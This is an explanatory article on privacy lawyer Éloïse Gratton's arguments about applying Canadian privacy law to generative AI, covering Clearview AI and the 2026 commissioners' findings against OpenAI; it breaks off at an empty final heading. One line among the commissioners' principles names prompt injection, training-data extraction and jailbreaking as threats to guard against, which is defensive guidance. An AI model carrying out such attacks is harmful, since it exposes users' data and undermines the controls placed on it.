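# Éloïse Gratton on applying Canadian privacy law to generative AI

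## Who is Éloïse Gratton, and how do Canada's privacy laws reach AI?

Éloïse Gratton is a Canadian privacy lawyer and a partner at the law firm Osler, Hoskin & Harcourt, where she co-chairs the national privacy and data management practice. She argues that Canada's existing privacy laws can govern generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, provided regulators read those laws flexibly and give companies credit for technical safeguards. Canada has no general AI statute, so what a company may do with personal information when it builds or uses an AI model depends largely on how regulators read the privacy laws.

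According to Osler's profile of her, *Éloïse Gratton, Ad. E*, Gratton advises corporations and their boards on compliance, cyber incidents and AI, and represents clients in investigations by privacy regulators. A flexible reading of the law would suit many of those clients, though that doesn't make the reading wrong. She joined the Quebec bar in 1998 and the Ontario bar in 2022, and holds a doctorate in law from Université Paris 2 Panthéon-Assas and the Université de Montréal, where she has also taught. Before joining Osler, she led the privacy practice at another large firm, Borden Ladner Gervais.

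Gratton also keeps a blog, where she posted *My speaking notes for the IAPP 2026 panel*, last updated on May 5, 2026. The notes set out her views on AI regulation, which she says are hers alone. The panel was part of a symposium of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), and one of the other two speakers was Brian Kennedy, senior privacy counsel at OpenAI. The day after she updated the notes, four Canadian privacy commissioners published their findings against OpenAI over ChatGPT.

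### Personal information and the risk of harm

Gratton was writing about the reach of privacy law a decade before ChatGPT. Privacy statutes in Canada and Europe protect "personal information", roughly any information about an identifiable individual. The definition dates from the early 1970s, when the worry was computerized databases. Gratton argued that a literal reading no longer works in *Thursday Thinkpiece* (2013), an excerpt from her book *Understanding Personal Information* published on the legal website Slaw. With enough effort, somebody can link almost any piece of data to a person, so the definition covers nearly everything, and companies pay for compliance that protects nobody. It can also cover too little. A company may use a nameless profile to make a decision that affects the person behind it, yet fall outside the law because it never learned the person's name.

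Gratton takes the purpose of these laws to be protecting people from harm, so she would count data as personal only where collecting, using or disclosing it creates a risk of harm. Collection and disclosure tend to cause subjective harm, where someone feels exposed or embarrassed, while use tends to cause objective harm, such as a refused loan. Gratton (2013), in *If Personal Information is Privacy's Gatekeeper*, turned this idea into a decision tree for working out whether data counts as personal.

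Canada's statutes still use the broad definition, but the harm test helps to explain what she now says about AI. A company that trains a language model on scraped web pages is not deciding anything about the people who appear in them, which matters much more on a harm-based view than under the statutory definition. Her test would not excuse everything AI developers do, however. A chatbot that repeats someone's medical history to a stranger has disclosed it, and disclosure is one of the points at which she thinks harm can occur.

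She then applied the same thinking to consent. In *Beyond Consent-based Privacy Protection* (2016), a submission to the federal privacy commissioner, Gratton called the "notice and choice" model unrealistic because people receive more information than they can take in. She preferred reinterpreting the law to amending it. Four months later, she told a parliamentary committee that companies should need express consent only where a practice might harm someone. Her examples, in the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2017), were a decision about a person's eligibility for something, a disclosure of sensitive or embarrassing information, and a practice that people would not expect.

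John Lawford of the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a consumer group, had warned the same committee shortly before she spoke that companies would ask for "a risk-based model, or more implied consent". He wanted MPs to refuse, arguing that companies often lacked informed consent already and that the remedy was to enforce the standard. When a later committee studied Bill C-27, a failed attempt to replace the federal law, Gratton again supported reducing the need for consent, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #91 for Industry, Science and Technology*. She tied this to other protections, under which a company that relied on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent would have to document its reasons, assess the risks and face penalties if it broke the law.

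### Four laws and four regulators

Four statutes govern how private organizations in Canada handle personal information. The federal one is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta each have their own, which generally replaces PIPEDA for activity within the province.

| Law | Whom it covers | Regulator | Powers after an investigation |
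| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIPEDA | Commercial activity in the rest of Canada; personal information that crosses a provincial or national border; federally regulated businesses, such as banks, everywhere | Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) | Non-binding recommendations |
| Quebec's Private Sector Act, which the amending statute Law 25 modernized | Enterprises that handle personal information about people in Quebec | Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) | Orders and fines |
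| Personal Information Protection Act of British Columbia (PIPA-BC) | Private organizations in British Columbia | Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia | Orders |
| Personal Information Protection Act of Alberta (PIPA-AB) | Private organizations in Alberta | Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta | Orders |

PIPEDA generally does not apply to charities, political parties, municipalities, universities, schools or hospitals, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of privacy laws in Canada*. The exception is commercial activity outside their main work, such as a university selling its alumni list.

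An online company can easily come under all four laws. OpenAI argued that British Columbia's regulator and the OPC could not both have jurisdiction over it, since PIPA-BC does not apply where PIPEDA does. The four regulators rejected this argument in their joint report, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026). They reasoned that PIPA-BC governs what a company does within the province and that the two laws work side by side. They also held that PIPEDA applies to a foreign company with a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, even if it has no office or staff there. They found that OpenAI had such a connection even before it launched ChatGPT, partly because it had trained its models on personal information from Canadian sources. A foreign AI developer can therefore fall under Canadian law before it has any Canadian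 customers.

The federal regulator, the OPC, has the widest jurisdiction but the weakest powers. If a company ignores its recommendations, the OPC can name the company publicly or take it to court, as it did with Nexopia, a social network for teenagers. Gratton told MPs in 2017 that stronger powers might encourage compliance, but she worried about combining penalties with a law as loosely worded as PIPEDA. She wanted penalties only where a practice was clearly illegal and the company had refused to change after a warning.

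### What the laws require

PIPEDA defines personal information as "information about an identifiable individual". Gowling WLG's *Guide to Doing Business in Canada* notes that this covers both public and private information. Opinions and rumours about a person count too. Some kinds of information are generally sensitive and need more protection. Tech News Day's *Privacy Commissioner's bulletin helps Canadian firms handle sensitive personal information* quotes an OPC list that includes health and financial data, ethnic origin, political opinions, biometric data, sexual orientation and religious beliefs.

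An organization normally needs a person's consent to collect, use or disclose their personal information. A person gives express consent by a clear act, such as ticking a box. An organization infers implied consent from the circumstances. For example, someone who gives a shop a delivery address implicitly agrees that the shop may pass it to the courier. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) states that organizations will generally need express consent where the information is likely to be sensitive, or where people would not reasonably expect the practice. Under PIPEDA, either kind of consent is valid only if the person can be expected to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what they are agreeing to. Quebec's Act also imposes specific duties to inform people and requires privacy settings that protect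 them by default.

Even with consent, an organization subject to PIPEDA must have an appropriate purpose, meaning one that a reasonable person would accept in the circumstances. British Columbia and Alberta require a reasonable purpose, and Quebec requires a "serious and legitimate reason". Regulators consider whether the organization needs the information and whether the benefits are proportionate to the loss of privacy, so a company with an acceptable goal can still fail the test by collecting too much.

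The difference between publicly accessible and publicly available information matters a lot for AI training. Publicly accessible information is anything people can read online without special permission, such as an open social media profile. Publicly available information is a much narrower class, which organizations may collect and use without consent. The Government of Canada's *Regulations Specifying Publicly Available Information* (2000) defines it for PIPEDA. A name, address and number in a public telephone directory qualify if the subscriber could have refused the listing. The other classes are business directories, statutory registries, court records, and publications such as magazines, books and newspapers.

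Each class has conditions. A publication counts only if the individual provided the information. With business directories, registries and court records, the new use must relate directly to the reason the information is there. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Interpretation Bulletin* gives the example of a bankruptcy on the public record, which an organization cannot disclose for debt collection without the person's consent. The appropriate purpose test still applies. British Columbia and Alberta define the term in their own regulations, but Quebec's Act has no such regulation. The federal list came into force in January 2001, before social media existed, and an open profile on a social network does not fit any of its classes.

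### Commissioners as default AI regulators

PIPEDA does not mention AI at all, as the Library of Parliament notes in HillNotes' *Privacy and Artificial Intelligence in Canada*. Bill C-27 would have added a separate Artificial Intelligence and Data Act for high-impact systems, but the bill died in January 2025. (Bill C-36, from June 2026, would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules.)

Gratton claims in her 2026 panel notes that privacy commissioners have filled this gap and become the "default regulator" of AI. She finds their involvement legitimate up to a point, since AI runs on data, much of it personal. But she worries about how well privacy statutes fit the complex AI systems that regulators now use them to judge. Legislatures wrote these statutes to protect personal information, in technology-neutral terms and without generative AI in mind. She sees a risk of well-intentioned overreach and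 thinks that even Quebec's recently modernized law leaves gaps.

Charles Morgan of McCarthy Tétrault has noticed the same shift. He said in Canadian Lawyer's *Privacy Commissioner offers up principles for using and developing generative AI systems* that the commissioners seemed to be "planting a stake in the ground". In *Bridging the Gap*, Gratton, Kosseim and colleagues planned to discuss how Law 25 works as a "de facto AI governance framework in Quebec". That wording comes from a joint agenda for four panellists, one of whom was Ontario's privacy commissioner. The federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, told MPs in February 2026 that AI regulation must rest on modernized privacy law, according to Carters' *AI Regulation Must Be Anchored in Privacy Law, says Privacy Commissioner* (2026).

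The age of the statutes is a fairly weak objection to applying them to AI. In their ChatGPT report, the commissioners cite a 2025 Supreme Court of Canada decision under which courts read legislation dynamically, so that it can apply to new technology consistently with its purpose. Gratton herself wants regulators to interpret PIPEDA with "flexibility, common sense, and pragmatism", a phrase the commissioners also quote from a 2004 Federal Court of Appeal ruling. Her point about how well the laws fit AI is stronger where AI causes problems that have little to do with personal information. The commissioners concede that ChatGPT raises social and ethical questions that are outside their mandate and that privacy law gives them no way to address.

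### The December 2023 principles

The commissioners' main guidance on generative AI is *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies*, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial and territorial counterparts issued jointly on December 7, 2023. Its nine principles address developers, who build generative AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use such systems in their own work. A company that further trains somebody else's model on its own data counts as a deployer. One organization can be both a developer and a deployer.

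1. Legal authority and consent. Everyone should know and document the legal basis for handling personal information, from training to the retirement of the system. Consent should be as specific as possible, and organizations should avoid deceptive design. Anyone who gets data from a third party should make sure that the third party collected it lawfully. An inference about an identifiable person, including a chatbot's output, counts as a new collection of personal information.
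2. Appropriate purposes. Developers should have testers attack the system to find harmful uses ("red teaming") and then reduce the risks they find. Deployers should watch for misuse and bias, report them to the developer, and never prompt a system to re-identify people in de-identified data.
3. Necessity and proportionality. Everyone should use anonymized, synthetic or de-identified data where personal information is not required. Deployers need evidence that the tool is necessary and likely to work. Potential usefulness is not enough, and they should consider more private alternatives.
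4. Openness. Developers should publish documentation of their training datasets, covering sources, legal authority, licences and filtering, and warn deployers of known failures. Deployers should tell people when they are dealing with a generative AI tool, and when one plays a part in a decision about them.
5. Accountability. Everyone should assess the risks in advance, for example through a privacy impact assessment (PIA), a documented review of a project's privacy risks and the measures that reduce them. Developers should make outputs traceable and explainable, or admit that they cannot, and commission independent audits. Deployers remain responsible for decisions they make with the system, and should let people challenge significant ones and ask for human review.
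6. Individual access. People should be able to see and correct their information, including information inside a model. Deployers that use AI in decisions should keep adequate records.
7. Limiting collection, use and disclosure. Public accessibility does not permit indiscriminate collection. Developers should filter personal information out of datasets before training, where possible and appropriate. Deployers should keep it out of prompts where they can, and should not normally retain prompts.
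8. Accuracy. Developers should have a way to update a model once they learn that its training data was wrong or out of date, and should disclose known limits such as a cut-off date. Deployers should check that outputs are accurate enough for the purpose, above all when they use them to make decisions about people.
9. Safeguards. Protection should match the sensitivity of the information. Everyone should guard against prompt injection (text that tricks a model into unplanned actions), attacks that extract training data, and jailbreaking, in which users override the controls. Developers should monitor for misuse, and deployers should check that their own data does not weaken the model's protections.

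The commissioners also name "no-go zones", purposes they consider off limits. These include collection that is otherwise unlawful, profiling that leads to discrimination contrary to human rights law, and uses likely to cause significant harm or threaten fundamental rights. Deployers should stop any use that falls into one of these zones. The commissioners tentatively expect three more for generative AI: malicious fakes, such as intimate images of a real person without consent; chatbots that deliberately nudge people into revealing personal information; and the publication of false or defamatory information about someone. They ask for particular care with children and groups that have suffered discrimination, and say developers should check training data for bias that could affect them.

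### Gratton's objection to the guidance

Gratton objects more to the principles' status than to their content. In her panel notes, she writes that the commissioners present them as non-binding but suggest that companies may need to follow many of them to comply with the law, "blurring the line between guidance and de facto regulation". She thinks that such guidance and a few decisions that depended heavily on their facts now serve as a rulebook, leading cautious companies to do more than the law requires.

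The commissioners had answered part of this in the document. They explain that although they use "should" throughout, "many of the considerations listed will be required for an organization to comply" with privacy law. They add that the principles do not bind any later investigation. On this account, the document mostly restates duties companies already had.

That is correct for much of the list. PIPEDA already covered consent, appropriate purposes, accuracy, access and safeguards before ChatGPT was released. Even the rule about inferences has a precedent. In November 2022 the CAI ruled on a tool that a Quebec school body, Val-des-Cerfs, used to predict which pupils might drop out, and treated the tool's indicators as a new collection of personal information. Gratton cites the same decision as an example of what worries her. Independent audits, red teaming and published dataset documentation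 are harder to trace to a particular duty in PIPEDA. The commissioners wrote "many" rather than "all", and did not mark which items are law and which are good practice. A company's lawyer who cannot tell which are which will probably advise following everything, and to that extent Gratton's description is fair.

A law-firm commentary, Mondaq's *Canadian privacy regulators weigh in on how to comply with privacy laws*, also predicted that the principles would influence later decisions, although they are not binding. Guidance can carry weight in an investigation. In the ChatGPT report, the commissioners relied on an earlier document, their Consent Guidelines, when they said that people must have a choice about uses that are not integral to a service. But the consent breaches they found were of specific sections of the statutes.

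Gratton supports guidance in principle. In 2017 she told MPs that businesses look to the OPC for it because PIPEDA is so flexible that they are unsure what to do, and in 2026 she still asks for "clearer prospective guidance". A version of the principles that cited a statutory section for each legal duty and labelled the rest as advice would address most of her complaint.

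## What is Gratton's case for training AI on information found online?

Developers train language models mostly on text copied from public web pages. These pages were the "vast majority" of OpenAI's training datasets, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. Much of the text is about people, and most of it falls outside the narrow class of publicly available information that organizations may use without consent. Gratton accepts in her 2026 panel notes that a strict reading of the law may require consent for training, but thinks there are "credible counterarguments". Her argument can be divided into five steps.

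1. People expect less privacy in what they make public. Gratton writes that Canadian courts, regulators and arbitrators have been fairly consistent about this. The point works for someone who posts about themselves with the privacy settings off. But a lot of what the web holds about a person came from somebody else. The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*, mentions party photos, gossip, accusations and non-consensual images. Less privacy is also not the same as none, and the statutes protect public information too.
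2. People expect others to index and aggregate that material. Gratton says courts have recognized this for search engines "and now, arguably, by AI systems". The word "arguably" carries a lot of weight here. A search result sends the reader to a page, and normally disappears some time after the owner deletes it. A model that has trained on the page keeps whatever it learned. Someone who wrote a forum post in 2009 could hardly have expected that.
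3. Training looks for patterns in language and does not target individuals. British Columbia's regulator, OIPC BC, and its three counterparts describe the first phase of training in similar terms: the model learns to predict the next word or part of a word. OpenAI called the personal information in its datasets incidental, according to Mondaq. This step holds only if the model does not give the information back, and a chatbot can answer questions about a named person. The law firm Dentons, discussing an opinion of the European Data Protection Board, warns that outsiders may still be able to infer personal data from a model, for example by querying it.
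4. Safeguards reduce the effect on privacy. Gratton notes that developers may filter, de-identify or transform personal information soon after they collect it. That helps only if the safeguards work and the developer had them in place before training. Sensitive details are the hardest case. Masking a name does little for someone whose rare illness, job and village all appear in the same paragraph.
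5. Express consent is often impracticable at this scale. This is hard to dispute. In ITIF's *Canada’s Privacy Ruling on AI Training Data Sets a Bad Precedent* (2026), the think tank calls it unfeasible to get express consent from billions of people, and Scassa also considers a consent requirement impractical here. But the statutes require consent unless an exception applies, and Gratton does not identify an exception for cases where asking is too difficult. Even ITIF concedes that the OPC applied the existing exceptions as written. PIPEDA does allow implied consent, but not for sensitive information, which any web-scale dataset is likely to contain.

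The argument is more useful for the appropriate purpose test than for consent. If a developer filters its data well and the model rarely reveals anything about anyone, the loss of privacy is small compared with the benefits, but that doesn't mean the people in the data consented.

### Data minimization

Under the privacy law principle of data minimization, organizations should collect no more personal information than they need. This conflicts with how language models are trained, since they tend to improve with broader and more varied text. Gratton argues that minimization in Canada is a test of necessity and proportionality "tied to a defined purpose". A developer must show that it needs the data for that purpose and that the loss of privacy is proportionate, but it need not use the least privacy-invasive dataset possible.

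Gratton would have developers exclude sources likely to contain a lot of sensitive information, mask direct identifiers before training, and remove duplicates so that the model is not trained repeatedly on the same personal details. She also includes controls on the finished model, such as refusing requests for private information. Refusals limit what the model reveals but do not reduce what the company has collected, so they are not really data minimization.

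Canadian law largely supports her reading. In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), the Court of Appeal for British Columbia set out the factors for judging whether a purpose is reasonable. One is whether less invasive means could achieve the same ends "at comparable cost and with comparable benefits". A developer could therefore reject an alternative that would make its model much worse, but it would have a harder time explaining why it kept millions of phone numbers that it could have filtered out cheaply.

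Whether text counts as necessary depends largely on how the company defines its purpose. If the purpose is to build a model that can discuss anything, almost any text seems necessary and the test excludes little. Gratton doesn't say how specific the purpose has to be.

### Foreign regulators

Gratton cites other countries as evidence that regulators can accept some collection of public data while demanding strong safeguards. France is her best example. She writes that its data protection authority, the CNIL, accepts that public information is not inherently private and that people may expect some reuse of it, within limits. CNIL's *AI* defines minimization much as she does. It requires data to be "limited to what is necessary for the defined objective", and applies this requirement more rigorously to sensitive data.

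The CNIL also accepts large training datasets and, in many cases, the reuse of online databases, according to a summary in the National Law Review. But developers should remove unnecessary personal information from the data. They should also check that the data was not collected unlawfully and that the new use is compatible with the original purpose. That last check would be difficult for a company that has scraped millions of unrelated websites.

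Her other two examples are weaker because she names no document for either. She says that the authority in the German state of Baden-Württemberg has indicated that people's reasonable expectations may extend to some AI training, depending on context and safeguards. She also says that South Korea's regulator allows the use of public data for AI development, provided there are safeguards such as minimization, de-identification and transparency. She adds that some European investigations into AI training have become narrower, moved to another authority or remained open, but an unfinished investigation doesn't show that a regulator approved the training.

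A legal difference also weakens the comparison with Europe. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets organizations rely on legitimate interests instead of consent, which, as Scassa points out, can allow them to train on public data. PIPEDA has no equivalent. The CNIL can be pragmatic without stretching the meaning of consent, while a Canadian commissioner who wants the same result has to rely on implied consent or a narrow exception. The European examples are therefore a better argument for amending PIPEDA than for reading it flexibly, although Gratton has tended to prefer a flexible reading.

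### The Val-des-Cerfs decision

Gratton names two of the fact-specific decisions that she thinks have come to be treated as general rules. One is the CAI's ruling on the dropout-prediction tool at Val-des-Cerfs, a public school service centre. The centre hired the accounting firm Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton to build the tool, which analyzed more than 300 types of data to identify Grade 6 pupils at high risk of dropping out within three years. Before giving the firm a copy of its database, the centre removed 80 pieces of information, including names, contact details and usernames, but each pupil still had a file number.

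The CAI opened an investigation on its own initiative after a newspaper reported on the project. The decision, Commission d’accès à l’information du Québec (2022), arose under Quebec's Access Act, which governs public bodies, and not under the Private Sector Act. The CAI made three main findings:

- The training data was still personal information. It was de-identified but not anonymized, because the centre's measures were not irreversible. The CAI took its definition of anonymized information from a provision of Law 25 that was not yet in force.
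- The centre did not need consent to use the data for this project. Predicting dropouts had a direct and relevant link to the original purpose of helping pupils succeed.
- The risk indicators counted as a new collection, so the centre had to make sure that it was necessary and tell parents about it. The centre argued that parents already received monthly news of any difficulties at school, but the CAI did not accept this as notice.

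The CAI ordered the centre to inform the parents, invited it to destroy a spreadsheet of results, and recommended a PIA before the centre started using the tool. It did not order the centre to abandon the project.

Gratton mentions the findings on de-identified data and indicators, but not the finding on consent, which would help her case. *The CAI rules on the interpretation of new AI requirements* (2022), a commentary from her former firm, BLG, advises private companies to learn from the decision because Quebec's two statutes are similar. So companies seem to read the decision as broadly as she says.

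How far that reading is justified depends on the system. The school centre could connect a file number to a pupil by looking it up in its own database. A developer that strips the names from scraped text has no such database, although a search engine can sometimes identify the person. The indicators were also scores about particular children, which staff might act on. A language model's parameters are nothing like those scores, but a chatbot's claim about a named person is fairly similar.

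### Clearview AI in the courts

Clearview AI, Gratton's other example, is an American company that scrapes photographs of faces from public websites such as Facebook and YouTube. Its software turns each face into a numerical identifier. When a client, typically a police force, uploads a photo, Clearview returns matching images and links to the pages where it found them. It had more than three billion images by 2017 and 30 billion by 2023, according to the Court of Appeal for British Columbia.

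The federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta privacy commissioners jointly investigated Clearview and found in February 2021 that it had broken all four of their laws. It had no consent, and they held that social media pages were not legally "publicly available" information. They also found its purpose unreasonable, describing it as mass identification and surveillance by a private company. The facial data was extremely sensitive and included children's faces. Clearview used it for purposes unrelated to why people had posted their photos, and in ways that could harm them.

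Clearview left the Canadian market during the investigation but kept collecting images of faces. The three provincial commissioners ordered it to change its practices, and it challenged each order in court.

In British Columbia, Clearview lost in December 2024 and again on appeal in February 2026. The Court of Appeal found that the commissioner had reasonably interpreted the exception for a "publication" as excluding social media. Authors create most of the content of books, magazines and newspapers, whereas users create the content of social networks. The court only had to decide whether the commissioner's interpretation was reasonable, not whether another was possible.

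In May 2025, Justice Feasby of the Alberta Court of King's Bench also thought the commissioner's narrow interpretation was reasonable, but found that the resulting rule violated freedom of expression under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. In the reasoning, much of which Sookman (2025) reproduces, the judge held that scraping can deserve protection when it is part of a process that conveys meaning. The Alberta rule would also have required Google to get consent from everyone whose information it indexes, and the judge saw no justification for that. The judge reasoned that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to find what they post.

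The judge struck the reference to magazines, books and newspapers from the regulation. "Publication" then took its ordinary meaning, "something that has been intentionally made public", which includes material posted online without privacy settings. Clearview still lost, because Alberta's law separately requires a reasonable purpose and the judge upheld the commissioner's finding that Clearview had none.

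This ruling is the best legal support for Gratton's argument, though its reach is uncertain. Sookman thinks it strongly suggests that companies can collect such information for AI training if people would view the purpose as reasonable. BLG's *Alberta judgment opens the door to the legitimization of data scraping* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Scassa finds it "entirely possible" that the judge would accept AI training, but the case was about facial recognition and the court did not decide the point. The Alberta exception also still applies only where it is reasonable to assume that the person provided the information, so it does not cover what others post about them.

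The ruling changed only Alberta's regulation and may not be final. OIPC Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021), the regulator's page on the case, lists an appeal for October 9, 2026, but no result. When the Ontario Bar Association reviewed the litigation, Clearview had obtained a partial sealing order in Quebec but no decision on the merits.

Gratton is right that the finding about Clearview's purpose does not transfer easily to other companies. Justice Feasby wrote that it "does not apply to other organizations", because the test is individualized. A face-matching service for police is very different from a language model. But the narrow reading of "publicly available" depends on where the information came from, not on what the company does with it, so under PIPEDA and PIPA-BC it affects a language model developer that scrapes the same social media pages as much as it affects Clearview.

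### Would developers exclude Canadian data?

Gratton warns that tougher enforcement could push developers to leave Canadian sources, or content from Canadian users, out of their training data. Canadians would then get worse products, less accurate about the country's institutions and less capable in its two official languages. ITIF goes further, arguing that requiring express consent would effectively prohibit developing frontier AI in Canada. Neither names a developer that has excluded Canadian data or estimates how much worse a model would be without it.

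The limited evidence mostly goes against Gratton's prediction. OpenAI responded to the ChatGPT investigation by masking personal information such as names and phone numbers in its training data, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*. Clearview stopped selling in Canada but kept collecting images of Canadians' faces, the reverse of what Gratton predicts. The Val-des-Cerfs decision also does not seem to have ended the use of AI tools for preventing dropout in Quebec's schools. A notice to parents from CSSHBO, another school body, describes such a tool and refers to the great majority of the province's school bodies in 2024–2025.

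Clearview's response to litigation in Illinois does support Gratton. The company agreed to take steps to stop acquiring facial data from that state's residents, so legal pressure can make a company exclude a particular place. For a language model, though, dropping Canadian websites would be a clumsy way to avoid privacy law, since foreign sites also contain information about Canadians. Developers may also have copyright reasons to avoid Canadian sources. MLT Aikins' *Understanding Copyright And Privacy Issues Related To Data Scraping* (2025) notes that Canadian news companies sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in November 2024.

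Even if correct, Gratton's forecast would not settle whether developers should have to get consent. Someone whose former partner writes about their illness online, or a child in a relative's holiday photos, never chose to publish anything and cannot change the privacy settings on another person's account. Gratton wants developers to honour opt-outs, but people can't opt out of a dataset if they don't know they are in it. A consent rule protects them by requiring the company not to use their information unless they agree. The British Columbia court connects this kind of control to a person's autonomy and dignity. Technical safeguards may reduce the harm, but the company decides which ones to use.

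Consent is still an awkward way to protect these people. A developer cannot ask for consent from someone it has not identified, and identifying everyone in a dataset to ask them would itself intrude on their privacy. Scassa would prefer a legitimate-interests exception that requires the company to assess and manage the risks.

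## What did the commissioners decide about ChatGPT?

All four commissioners found that OpenAI had broken Canadian privacy law when it trained the early models behind ChatGPT. They disagreed about whether it had since fixed the problems. The federal commissioner thought that OpenAI's new safeguards and promises were enough, and accepted that the company could rely on implied consent to train future models. The commissioners for British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec left the consent complaint unresolved.

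### The investigation

The case began with one person's complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed their personal information without consent. The OPC announced its investigation on April 4, 2023, according to Lifshitz, Hung and Crimi (2026) in *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*. In May 2023, the OPC closed that complaint and opened a broader investigation with the three provincial regulators. The four regulators sent OpenAI a preliminary report, received its reply in September 2025, and published their findings on May 6, 2026.

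The investigation covered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that ran ChatGPT when the investigation started. OpenAI had retired both by the time the findings came out. The commissioners did not test any later model, although they considered the safeguards that OpenAI said it had added.

The commissioners' evidence consisted mainly of written submissions from OpenAI's lawyers, interviews with its employees, and tests of ChatGPT that investigators ran in the OPC's laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, citing security and confidentiality, so the commissioners had to infer what was in the training data from the kinds of website that OpenAI had not filtered out. That inference is fairly safe, because the data contained trillions of words from sources that included social media and forums. OpenAI's newer safeguards are harder to judge without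 access to its systems.

OpenAI trained the models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learned to predict text from scraped web pages, which made up more than 99% of the data, and from a small amount of licensed material. In fine-tuning, OpenAI improved the model's answers using ideal responses written by human trainers, the trainers' rankings of the model's attempts, and a subset of users' chats. The commissioners looked at each data source separately.

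### A legitimate purpose, but too much data

The commissioners accepted that developing and running ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose. They recognized benefits such as translation, coding and help with research. The CAI also accepted that a model must be trained on some personal information to learn how such information fits into a sentence.

The commissioners found that OpenAI's collection of data from scraped pages and licensed datasets was too broad, and that its benefits did not outweigh the risks to privacy. OpenAI had removed duplicates and some harmful content, such as hate speech and spam. For GPT-4 it also removed sites that compile personal details, such as familytreenow.com. But it did not screen out social media or websites aimed at children.

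OpenAI argued that models need informal conversation to learn how people use language, and that no less intrusive method would produce a comparable model. It cited a 2025 Google experiment with differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits how much a model can learn from any one record. Google's model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

The commissioners rejected this argument because OpenAI had since built a filter that masks personal details before training. They thought this proved that a less invasive method would have been available for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But a tool from several years later is weak evidence of what OpenAI could have built in 2022, or at what cost. The commissioners had a better case on the websites for children, because OpenAI was already removing other categories of site and probably could have removed these too.

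OpenAI also said it knew of no case in which Canadian commissioners had accepted a company's purpose but still ruled against its handling of publicly accessible information. The commissioners cited the OPC's 2020 decision on RateMDs, a website that publishes reviews of health practitioners. The OPC had accepted the reviews but not the practice of removing them for payment. A developer therefore can't assume that having a more respectable purpose than Clearview AI's makes it safe.

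### Why implied consent failed for scraped pages

OpenAI relied on implied consent for the scraped pages. It cited the benefits of AI, the amount of text models need, its published privacy policy and its safeguards, and argued that notifying everyone was impossible. It thought the balance of interests favoured letting people opt out.

The federal, British Columbia and Alberta commissioners rejected this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two grounds. The first was the sensitivity of the datasets, which they found must have included medical and financial details, political and religious beliefs, and information about children. OpenAI replied that the pages were public and that it had not organized the data by person, but this did not persuade the commissioners.

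The second was that people could not reasonably have expected the practice. OpenAI relied on the Alberta ruling in the Clearview case about what people expect of search engines. The commissioners agreed that adults who publish something about themselves can expect less privacy, but gave several reasons for treating AI training differently:

- ChatGPT was new. A search engine at that time helped people find existing pages, whereas ChatGPT wrote new text that could include false statements about someone.
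- Some of the posts were years or even decades old, and their authors could not have foreseen this use.
- Other people had posted some of the information, possibly without the knowledge of the person it described.
- People can edit or delete a social media profile, but they lose that control once a company has scraped it.
- An opt-out does not help people who are unaware of the training. Website owners could not block OpenAI's own crawler until August 2023, after the company had collected most of the data.

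OpenAI suggested that some people might have learned about its practices from news coverage and then visited its website. The commissioners called this speculative and noted that by then OpenAI would already have had these people's information.

### Licensed data, chats and answers

Licensed datasets were less of a problem, though they can still contain sensitive information, such as a news story about someone suspected of a crime. OpenAI's contracts required its suppliers to comply with data protection law, and later versions added assurances about notice and consent. The commissioners expect OpenAI to keep checking that suppliers have valid consent or can rely on an exception. The CAI considered the current contracts reasonable.

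The commissioners accepted the use of chats for training as proportionate because OpenAI used only a small subset, separated the chats from users' accounts, and filtered them. But the federal, British Columbia and Alberta commissioners held that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, because the filter missed things like opinions and health conditions and many users did not understand that their chats might train a model. A single notice at sign-up was not enough. People who used the free web version without an account saw the notice only after typing their first prompt.

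Few Canadian users had opted out by October 2023, but the commissioners did not take this as agreement. Until April 2024, anyone who opted out through the account settings also lost their chat history, which the commissioners called a "deceptive design pattern".

The CAI was more lenient about the notice, finding that account holders and app users had received enough information, although people on the free web version had not. It was stricter about the settings. Quebec's Private Sector Act has required the most protective privacy settings by default since September 22, 2023, but ChatGPT used chats for training unless the user switched this off. OpenAI argued that the rule covered only disclosing information to others. The CAI disagreed and recommended that OpenAI keep training on chats off unless a user turns it on.

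ChatGPT can also disclose personal information in its answers. OpenAI said that GPT-3.5 blocked private or sensitive information 98% of the time and GPT-4 100% of the time, but did not substantiate these figures. It had not measured how often the models revealed opinions or rumours about people. The three commissioners found that OpenAI needed express consent for disclosures that were sensitive or that people would not expect. The CAI applied its own consent rules and also found a breach.

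### The remaining issues

- Openness: OpenAI described its training data so vaguely that readers would not necessarily realize it could include their old blog or forum posts. The CAI made no finding on this.
- Accuracy: OpenAI had not tested how accurate ChatGPT was about people, and its warning appeared in small grey type at the bottom of the page. The CAI made no finding here either, because Quebec's accuracy rule covers only information used to make a decision about someone.
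- Access and deletion: OpenAI acted on requests about training data only if it could link the information uniquely to the person asking. It could not remove information from a trained model, so it blocked the information from appearing in answers.
- Retention: OpenAI launched ChatGPT without a formal retention policy for personal information, and had no schedule for deleting raw scraped data.
- Accountability: OpenAI released ChatGPT despite known problems. The commissioners quoted a co-founder who had said that factual accuracy was the company's biggest concern before the launch.

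### How the regulators ended apart

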